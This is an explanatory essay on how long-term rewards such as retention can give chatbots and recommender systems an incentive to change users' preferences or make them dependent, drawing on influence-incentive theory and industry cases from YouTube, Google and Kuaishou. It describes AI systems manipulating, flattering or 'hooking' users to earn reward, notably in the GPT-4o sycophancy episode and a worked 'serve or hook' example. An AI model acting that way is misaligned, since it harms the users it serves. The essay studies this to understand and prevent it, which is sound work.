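# Long-Term Rewards for Chatbots and the Incentive to Change Users' Preferences and Dependence

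## Credit horizons, user feedback and dependence: the basic ideas

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text, which their developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. In much of this further training, the developer gives each response a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Usually the reward comes from a judgement someone makes right away, such as a rating of the answer. It can also come from what the user does later, such as opening the app again the next day, still using it a month later, or keeping a subscription. Rewards that depend on later behaviour are called long-term rewards.

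Long-term rewards appeal to developers because a user may like an answer at first and later find it useless. But these rewards depend on the user's later behaviour, and a chatbot's answers can change the user. She may return because the chatbot served her well, but also because she has formed a habit, can no longer manage without it, or has come to like different things. The same problem arises for recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a person sees, and much of the theory comes from research on them.

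Suppose a user starts using a chatbot in early March for help with emails to a difficult manager, and then comes back every day for three months. In the first week she receives about seventy responses. In June the company has to decide whether to count her three months of visits as a success for those seventy responses, and so whether to train the model to produce more like them. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". The company adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Short, frequent visits would fit both remarks. But a user who has settled things with her manager may have no reason to come back, and a count of return visits would then record that success as a failure.

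### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, uses a few basic terms to describe such decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces them with the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. At first it switches at random, but after many trials it learns a rule: heat a cold room, and stop heating once the room is warm. The reward is the number that training tries to maximize, and the rule is the policy. For a chatbot, the policy is the trained model itself, which maps the conversation so far to a response.

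When the thermostat switches the heater on, it changes the room's temperature, which determines its later rewards. If a chatbot's reward depends on the user's later behaviour, the user takes the place of the room. The chatbot's responses act on the user state, which is everything about the user that affects her later behaviour and judgements, such as her tastes, beliefs, habits, skills and mood.

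Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard quantity that training tries to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here r₀ is the reward at the moment of the response, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on up to step T, the horizon, after which rewards don't count. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes rewards count for less the later they come. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average value of this sum, so a response gets credit for its immediate reward and for every later reward up to the horizon.

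Suppose that one step is one day, and that the company gives a reward of 1 for each of the 90 days after a response on which the user comes back. The discount factor then decides how much of her spring counts towards that response:

| Discount factor per day | Weight of a visit after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Total credit for 90 daily visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
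| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.00008 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |

Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) call a learner with a discount factor of 0 "myopic", the usual term, because it maximizes only the immediate reward. The developer can also leave the discount factor at 1 and cut the sum off after, say, a week. Either the discount factor or the cutoff sets the credit horizon, which is how far in the future an outcome can be and still count towards the reward for a response. The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. At ten messages a day, a discount factor of 0.99 per message is about 0.9 per day, so the third row of the table becomes the second.

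### Which response earned the visit?

A user who gets ten responses a day receives about nine hundred in three months, but at the end the company observes only that she is still using the chatbot. Splitting the credit for that outcome among the responses is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. The crudest solution gives every response the same share. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, points out that this teaches a model little even on tasks of ten to a hundred turns. When such a task fails, one wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Three months of chatbot use is a longer and much noisier task, since the user may have stayed because of an answer on day 4 or a new job on day 30.

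It may not even be possible to tell from the logs whether a response helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small construction that can be adapted to chatbots. In a version for chatbots, a hidden fact about each user, as random as a coin toss, determines whether the model gives her response A or response B, and every user comes back. Two different situations could produce these records. In the first, the users who got A would have left if they had got B, and the others would have stayed either way, so A is better at keeping people. In the second, the users who got B would have left if they had got A, and the others would have stayed either way, so A is worse. No method that uses only the text, the response and the outcome can tell which situation is the real one.

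A company can get around this with an experiment that randomly assigns users to different models and compares how many stay. This gives a reliable average over many people but doesn't show why they stayed.

### Training on human ratings

Ordinary chatbot training avoids most of these difficulties by keeping the horizon very short. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences and score any response. The chatbot then responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that score higher. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts and the last stage used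 about 31,000.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that in this setup, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode. The response does not determine the next prompt, so the sum of rewards contains no later step for it to affect. The horizon is often a single step, though developers can also treat a whole conversation as one longer episode. Implementations usually set the discount factor to 1, but this only makes the pieces of text within one response count as parts of the same action, and the sum still excludes anything that happens a week later.

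A short horizon also causes problems. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings from a single session favour whatever feels supportive in the moment, often agreement and validation, even when the user would be better off with a challenge. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the thumbs data. In its first notice, reproduced in the community forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use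 develops over time. The natural response is to wait longer before judging an answer.

### User signals by delay

Developers can choose among signals that take different amounts of time to arrive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, mentions several of the quicker ones, up to whether the user returns the next day. Retention, the share of users still using a product after a given time, and spending decisions come later.

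| Delay | Signal | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Thumbs up or down, heart reaction | A verdict on one response |
| Minutes | Continued conversation, tone of the next message | A reaction to one response, which the developer has to interpret |
| One day | Next-day return | A decision to open the product again |
| 30 days | 30-day retention | Continued use, after hundreds of responses |
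| Months | Starting, renewing or cancelling a subscription | Willingness to pay, which also depends on price and rival products |

Signals lower in the table are closer to what a company wants to know but less informative about any particular response. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than reactions to a message. Developers therefore look for a proxy, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for a slow one. Meta's researchers counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day, and compared retention with first-day reactions, adjusting for how much each user had used the chatbot that day. An increase of ten percentage points in the rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds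 for thumbs down.

These links are modest. Only about 0.1% of all messages receive a heart, so a rise of ten percentage points is enormous, and a correlation cannot show that getting more hearts would make users stay. The team still chose hearts as its reward partly because they correlated with retention. Each response then gets its credit immediately, but retention influenced the choice of what to credit.

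### Four readings of a return visit

Suppose the company has solved the credit problem and knows that the first week's responses brought the user back. It still has to decide how to interpret her visits.

Her return visits may reflect usefulness. The emails got better, the chatbot keeps saving her time, and she would stop coming if it stopped helping. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, argue that for recommender systems a return visit is better evidence of usefulness than a click or a long session. In their model, each session makes later visits more likely through momentary gratification, whose effect fades quickly, and through real value, whose effect lasts. They prove that, under mild conditions, a platform could separate the two using only the timing of visits. In simulations, recommendations based on the lasting effect served users far better than those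 based on engagement (observed use such as clicks and session length). But the approach depends heavily on the assumption that only real value has a lasting effect. It counts anything that keeps users returning over the long term as value, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

Habits can also last. After a few weeks, the user may open the app at breakfast without deciding to, even with nothing to ask. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it hopes someone will take it away. They model a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. If an item appeals to the impulsive one, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, the deliberate one chooses whether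 to stay. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive decision-maker, but because there is one, a platform can lengthen sessions while making them less valuable to the user, until the deliberate one decides to quit altogether. The platform in this model aims to make users happy, not to profit, and fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they want.

Dependence is reliance that is hard to give up or that displaces a person's own abilities or relationships. By June the user may find that she cannot write a difficult email alone, or that she now tells the chatbot what she used to tell a friend. Heavy reliance need not be dependence, since plenty of people rely on a calculator and lose nothing they care about. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse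 it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so she may endorse relying on Claude for it, unless she has said that she wants to improve.

That test runs into trouble with the last possibility, changed taste. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has been rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health increases that satisfaction more than reminding her of her plan does. In the end she eats badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. If asked to reflect, she would endorse the result, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified. We can't tell from the record of her satisfaction whether her earlier or later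 preferences should take priority.

All four can produce the same record of ninety visits, and more than one can be present at once. For example, the user may turn to the chatbot out of habit and get real help with a task she could once do alone.

### When influence is the purpose

Users may also want a chatbot to change them. A student who learns algebra from one gains new skills and perhaps different interests. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the main value of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Anderson and colleagues point to mentors, coaches and therapists, whom people trust because they will say unwelcome things for the sake of a later benefit. Since that benefit arrives days or weeks after the conversation, a reward that stops at the end of the turn cannot capture it. What the developer measures matters as much as how long it waits. A reward for return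 visits may also miss the benefit, because a student who has understood algebra has one less reason to come back.

The central claim about long-term rewards is that they can reinforce both good and bad influence on users. If the reward depends on what a user does weeks later, and responses can change her in ways that affect what she does, the highest-scoring policy may be one that changes her. The same reward can reinforce teaching her a skill or making her dependent. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it, because training reinforces whatever tends to come before reward. Researchers say there is an influence incentive when every reward-maximizing policy makes the user's state develop differently than it would have with no intervention.

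Whether this is a concern depends on whether a long credit horizon creates such an incentive, in theory and in the products people use, and, if it does, whether a shorter horizon would remove it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the horizon alone can settle the matter. A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people and to be rewarded for the results. But clickbait is rewarded within a single step, and the user's resulting loss of trust only affects the reward if the horizon is long enough to include it.

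## How a longer horizon rewards a model for changing the user

A long credit horizon makes it pay to change a user only if three things hold. The chatbot's responses have to affect the user's later state, that state has to affect the later reward, and the horizon has to be long enough to count that reward. Together they form a chain:

response today → user state next month → reward next month

All of this is plausible for the user who gets help with emails to her manager. After a month of ready-made drafts, she may trust her own writing less. If so, she will probably open the app more often, and a reward that counts ninety days of visits will credit the extra ones to the drafts. If any of these steps doesn't happen, training no longer favours the drafts for reducing her confidence, though she may still lose it.

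### Drawing the chain

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a test for such chains that requires only a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of what affects what. The diagram has a decision node for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it is trained to maximize, and further nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and her opinions affect her clicks.

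Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a user's opinions when influencing them is a means of getting clicks. The test starts with a policy that earns the most clicks and keeps its posts the same, but gives the user the opinions she would have had after seeing different posts. The incentive exists if this changes the expected number of clicks for every best policy.

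Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable in question, to the utility. If no path runs from posts to opinions, changing the posts leaves the user's opinions the same, and if none runs from opinions to clicks, changing her opinions leaves the clicks the same. Either gap rules the incentive out, whatever numbers the model uses. If the full path exists, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the actual numbers might not. The researchers add that their results cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that drawing the arrows requires knowing the causal relationships.

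The drawing also suggests which causal link a designer could remove. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), an earlier version of the same theory, Carey, Langlois and colleagues see little hope of stopping posts from affecting opinions, but the designer can stop the new opinions from affecting the reward. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase its reward. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts, which the designer might achieve by training the predictor on people who each saw a single post. Carey and colleagues also warn that if another variable closely tracks the user's opinions and still affects the reward, the system may choose the same posts as before.

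The diagram must include time to show the effect of the horizon. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with a user state, a post and a reward at every step. Today's post affects tomorrow's user state, which affects tomorrow's reward. If the system maximizes the sum of rewards, a path runs from today's post through tomorrow's user state to the utility. If training counts only today's reward, tomorrow's clicks still happen, but they are no longer part of the utility, so the path doesn't reach it. This removes only the incentive to change the user for the sake of later steps. A response can still earn more by influencing the user before she rates it, much as clickbait does.

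Giving a chatbot credit only for today's rating doesn't guarantee that the user stays as she was. It may still write such good emails for her that she forgets how to write them herself. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is a side effect because the chatbot has no incentive to cause it. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper gave the example of Alice and her diet, use the broader definition of an influence incentive given earlier, which includes side effects because they change people too. The weakness of this definition is that it requires a comparison with "no intervention", which is hard to define for a product that someone already uses in her daily work.

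### A reward function that changes with the person

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is fixed, which suits a thermostat but not a person whose judgements change. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

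- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ (theta), the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects her evaluation of an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, the transition rule. Given the current outside state, the current θ and the action, it gives the probability of each next outside state and each next θ.
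- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition rule allows an action to change the person, and the family of reward functions allows the changed person to score the same action differently. What the five parts leave open is whose scores should count. The real-time reward objective, one of eight options that the paper compares, scores each step by the person as she is at that step. Leaving out the outside state for brevity, the total over H steps is:

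U = R(a₀ | θ₀) + R(a₁ | θ₁) + … + R(a_H₋₁ | θ_H₋₁)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize total engagement come close to this objective even though nobody chose it, because a click reflects what appeals to the user when she clicks. A reward for return visits has the same feature, since whether she comes back in June depends on what she wants in June, regardless of what she wanted in March.

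Keeping a separate reward function for each value of θ makes it possible to ask how the user in March would score what the chatbot does to her in June. One could instead treat θ as part of the state and keep a single reward function, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the model would then most naturally be read as adopting the real-time objective by default.

### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob never wants to see such content. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he always wants it. The appendix spells out the payoffs for another story with the same mathematics:

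| Bob's state when he scores the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A system that always does nothing earns a reward of 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. A system that always shows conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, before Bob's preferences have changed, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

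| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays from a horizon of three steps, which matches the threshold in the paper's main text. (One summary table in the appendix files the example under influence that is optimal at every horizon, but these payoffs rule that out.)

An appendix tells another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would welcome what happens to Diana, or at least mind it less. Since the two cases are identical in states, actions and rewards, any general rule for adding up rewards gives the same result for both.

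Over ten steps, Bob gets 800 points instead of 100, so a defender of the real-time objective could argue that he ends up better off if the payoffs are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this sum treats a point from natural Bob as worth the same as a point from conspiracy-theorist Bob, which the way a developer would learn these scores doesn't guarantee. Natural Bob could try to prevent the outcome by scoring his first exposure at −10,000. But if he may adjust his scores to get the result he wants, so may conspiracy-theorist Bob, and each could keep changing his scores indefinitely to outweigh the other's.

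Another example shows how much the objective depends on this comparison. A person in her ordinary state scores the system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. After being influenced, she scores everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Yet ten steps of inaction earn 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system earns the extra reward by making her score everything more generously. I find it hard to see how this serves her on any reading of the numbers.

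### When a long enough horizon always favours influence

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, their Theorem 1, for a simple class of DR-MDPs. If the best long-run average reward per step that the system can get after influencing the person is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best it can get without influencing her, then beyond a certain horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences her.

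The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a person with only two possible cognitive states. The outcome of every action is certain. The person changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a situation it can reach, and she can never change back.

The proof works because changing the person takes a limited number of steps, so the model gives up only a limited amount of reward to do it. After that, the model's total gain grows with every step, so over a long enough horizon it exceeds the reward given up.

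Real people break habits and respond unpredictably, so the assumptions are strong. Bob doesn't meet them, because he reverts as soon as the system does nothing. His case shows that reversible influence can also increase total reward if keeping it up sacrifices little reward. The condition about long-run averages matters more. In another example from the appendix, influence yields a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each later step. Leaving the person alone yields 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and less at every other length. Influence that wears off can therefore be worthwhile for a system optimizing over a quarter but not for one optimizing over a year.

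### Serve or hook: a worked example

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company gives a reward of 1 for each day a user opens the app, and the model can end up with either of two policies.

"Serve" helps the user with her emails and explains its changes. She uses it five days a week. "Hook" holds back part of each answer and dwells on what could go wrong with her manager. For the first three weeks, this mostly irritates her, and she uses it three days a week. By the fourth week, she is afraid to send an email without checking it with the chatbot, and she opens the app every day.

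Over H weeks, serving earns 5H. Hooking earns 3 × 3 + 7(H − 3) = 7H − 12 if H is at least 3.

| Horizon in weeks | Serve | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 35 | 37 |
| 12 | 60 | 72 |
| 52 | 260 | 352 |

A longer horizon brings the extra visits into the reward and gives them time to make up for the visits lost at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe both effects for influence in general. With a horizon of three weeks or less, the reward includes none of the extra visits. With four or five weeks, it includes some, but too few to offset the early losses. At six weeks, the gains equal the losses, and from seven weeks on, hooking the user earns more reward than not doing so.

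A discount factor can replace the cutoff. With an endless horizon and a weekly discount factor γ, serving is worth 5/(1 − γ). Hooking is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + 7γ³/(1 − γ), which simplifies to (3 + 4γ³)/(1 − γ). Hooking is therefore worth more when 3 + 4γ³ exceeds 5, which happens when γ is above about 0.794, or about 0.968 per day. Serving is worth more at a daily discount factor of 0.9 and hooking is worth more at 0.99, although both might look like sensible settings.

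More generally, suppose hooking a user loses c visits a week for n weeks and then gains g visits a week. This increases the discounted total of visits when γⁿ exceeds c/(c + g). A hook that works quickly, loses few visits or gains many will increase the total even at a fairly short horizon.

Hooking also has to work often enough. Suppose it succeeds with only some users, and the rest keep coming three days a week. If it succeeds with three quarters of users, the average after the third week is six visits, and hooking wins from week 10 instead of week 7. If it succeeds with half or fewer, the average never rises above five, and hooking doesn't win at any horizon. So whether hooking wins depends on how easily the product changes people as well as on the length of the horizon.

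The same figures could have a very different cause. A chatbot that makes the user write her own first drafts might annoy her for three weeks, after which she takes on more ambitious writing and wants feedback every day. A company that sees only the visits would reward both policies equally.

### Why nobody has to intend it

None of these calculations requires the model to plan. If responses that leave users a little less sure of themselves tend to be followed by more visits, training reinforces those responses, whether or not the model has any concept of dependence.

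*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell intended effects from unintended ones. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have served its goals equally well, provided that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them.

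Suppose the user were certain to become a daily visitor after three weeks, even if the chatbot served her well. Serving would then earn 5 a week for three weeks and 7 a week afterwards, which beats hooking. A model that had been hooking her in order to get daily visits would switch to serving, while one that had merely kept a tendency reinforced in training would go on hooking. In the original situation, both models earn the same reward and treat the user the same way.

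Ward and colleagues also describe a recommender system that can earn the same reward from good and bad behaviour. It maximizes watch time for a user who likes either comedy or drama, and it has access to her preference. She watches anything that matches her taste, but she also watches addictive content, so showing her either one earns the maximum reward. There is no influence incentive in the strict sense, because one of the best policies is harmless, but the reward doesn't favour that policy over showing addictive content. If the system predicted her taste correctly only nine times in ten, the reward would favour addictive content, which would still earn 1, while matching her taste would earn 0.9 on average.

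### Could a model actually learn this?

A trained model may not act on an incentive in its objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive being present and a learner pursuing it, and note that some training methods hide an incentive from the learner. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues write that a system might not pursue an incentive to influence people because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its policy is only a local optimum.

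These obstacles make hooking hard to learn. Suppose that during training the model serves by default and tries hooking in a random tenth of weeks. If it takes three weeks of hooking in a row to change a user, only one user in a thousand will get them in her first three weeks. For nearly everyone else, a week of hooking only leads to two fewer visits. The early evidence therefore favours serving, and training may settle on it. Even when hooking works, the extra visits come weeks later, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

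This is a good reason to doubt that any particular chatbot has learned such a strategy, but a weaker reason to think that none will. With a million users, one in a thousand is still a thousand cases. A model's habits also tend to stay the same from week to week. If a version of the model has a slight tendency to make people doubt themselves, every user is exposed to it every week, so the effect doesn't depend on three unlucky weeks in a row. Developers also try to increase data, training and capacity, so an obstacle that protects users of one model may be gone in the next.

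A system can also pursue long-term rewards without planning months ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender system that predicts a long-term measure, such as retention, for each item it could show and picks the item with the highest prediction. The company then retrains the predictor on the results and repeats the process. They show that if the predictions become accurate enough, this process converges to the policy that a system optimizing over the long term would have found. Each choice looks short-sighted, but it takes later rewards into account because the predictions include them.

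Accurate prediction is difficult, though, because users, content and products keep changing. Companies also filter and reorder what the system picks. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet studied how much these complications reduce a real recommender system's ability to influence people.

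## How recommender platforms moved from clicks to retention

Recommender platforms have moved in stages toward judging recommendations by their effects over longer periods, usually because the existing measure had begun to reward something they didn't want. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and then added satisfaction surveys. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, went further and trained its system on how soon people return. Platforms mostly kept the older measures when they added new ones.

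### Clicks and watch time

YouTube began building recommendations in 2008 with a single "Trending" page that ranked videos by popularity. Its recommendations later favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube describes the problem with clicks in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that seems to offer them, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. She tries another video and finds another fan talking, so she clicks more than she would have if the first video had shown the highlights.

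In March 2012 YouTube gave more weight to watch time when suggesting videos, and in October it announced the same change for search. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube explained that its old approach rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said that longer viewing would also bring its partners more revenue. Views fell by 20% immediately, according to Goodrow, but YouTube kept the change.

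Under the new measure, YouTube also favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". It told creators that changing a video's length would not in itself help, because the system measured how much the video contributed to a longer session. A two-minute repair video would contribute very little if viewers found the answer they needed and then left the site.

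### Asking viewers what they valued

Goodrow concedes that watch time also included the nights when he stayed up late watching random videos. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube thought the metric had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The company was then planning a measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

By 2021 YouTube was using what Goodrow calls valued watch time. Surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos rated four or five count as valued watch time. Since most people don't answer, YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

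Surveys can reveal that a viewer regrets an hour that watch time would count as a success. But viewers answer according to their current beliefs, including any they formed from earlier videos. Goodrow gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube does not want to recommend those videos, so for news and information it also uses human evaluators' judgements of accuracy and authority, which can override the satisfaction signals.

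### Experiments that measure a change in the user

Google's search ads team had a different problem with short-term measures. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. An ordinary A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups and compares the results, can end before this happens. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a way to measure the learning itself:

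1. Both groups see the same ads for a while, to check that the groups behave alike.
2. One group sees the new version for about three months, while the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups see the same ads again. If one group now clicks less, the earlier months must have changed its users.

The last stage, called a post-period, gives no results until the treatment ends. The team therefore added a second experiment that gives the new version to a different random set of users each day. These users have spent nearly all their time with the old version. On that day they see the same thing as people who have had the new version for weeks, so comparing the two groups shows how much the long-exposed group has changed.

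In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new stable level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the changes to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

Google's experience with ads is a strong case for a long horizon. Users could protect themselves by ignoring ads, which eventually cost Google money, so measuring for longer gave the company a reason to treat them better. But a post-period, which measures users' behavior after the experimental treatment ends, would detect a new habit equally well, and the company might record the extra visits as a success.

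### Predicting slow outcomes from early behaviour

Each study takes three months, so a company can't test every change this way. Hohnhold and colleagues used their completed studies to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to Google's ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Any proxy relies on relationships in past data, which may not hold for a new kind of change.

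*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) compares such proxies to surrogate endpoints in medicine. When the outcome of a clinical trial would take too long to observe, researchers may judge a treatment by an earlier health indicator. A video platform can do something similar by checking which early reactions tend to precede heavy use later. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses this reward for a recommendation:

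r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_m v_m

Each v is a reaction, such as play time, a like or a comment. The weights w come from a statistical analysis of how each reaction relates to the time users later spend in the app. In these weights, the "long-term satisfaction" of the title means future time in the app.

Noise is another reason to use a proxy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) tried to estimate from a short-video platform's logs how a new policy would affect the number of retained users. The estimates were so uncertain that they allowed for an increase of up to 300%, which no change to recommendations could plausibly cause. The researchers also tested a learned reward. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system in use at YouTube, which turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos meant to maximize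 long-term satisfaction.

### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live YouTube test that compared a myopic version of a recommender with one that predicted each video's contribution to engagement over a limited number of days.

Another YouTube system, called Reinforce, attracted more attention. It had to learn from records of what earlier recommenders had shown people. Those records are biased because a video that few people saw had little chance to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the remedy with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that ignores this imbalance favours the middle items, because it multiplies each item's value by how often the old system showed it. If the learner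 gives extra weight to rarely shown items, it finds the best one.

Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, presented Reinforce at a conference in February 2019. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Chen called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. Chen said that instead of recommending what was already familiar, "we can really lead the users toward a different state." A YouTube spokesman disputed that it was the most successful launch, and said its purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias towards popular content.

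Both descriptions could be right. Correcting the bias brings up videos that the old system neglected, and some viewers may develop new interests after watching them. But a rise in views doesn't show that this happened, because people watch different things when a platform recommends different things, even if their tastes stay the same. Changed tastes could be separated from changed recommendations with a post-period like the one Google used for ads, in which both groups get the same recommendations again and researchers check whether they still choose differently.

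### Training on the time until a user returns

Kuaishou's system makes the next visit part of the reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, set out to minimize this sum:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the time from the end of the user's current session to the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that session, and so on. Shorter gaps are better, so the reward is in effect the negative of their discounted sum. The discount factor γ is 0.95 per session, the value the team found worked best.

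Each time the app requests more videos, eight existing models predict the user's reactions to every candidate, such as how long she will watch and whether she will comment. The policy chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each model. The app adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals. When the user comes back, the system records how long she was away. Another model, the critic, learns to estimate the sum of future gaps from the user's state and the chosen weights, with later gaps counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to lower that estimate. The discount applies only between sessions, so the first videos in a session can get as much credit for her return as the last.

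Because the system discounts by session, its horizon in days depends on how often someone visits. A gap's weight halves about every 13 or 14 sessions, which is less than five days for someone who opens the app three times a day and about three months for someone who opens it once a week.

Return times are noisy because work or the weekend can also keep people away. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual gap by a predicted one, so that the policy gets credit when a user returns sooner than expected. They train separate policies for very active and less active users. They also keep an immediate reward for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, so that the policy has something to learn from before the user returns. The final objective weights the immediate and return-time parts equally.

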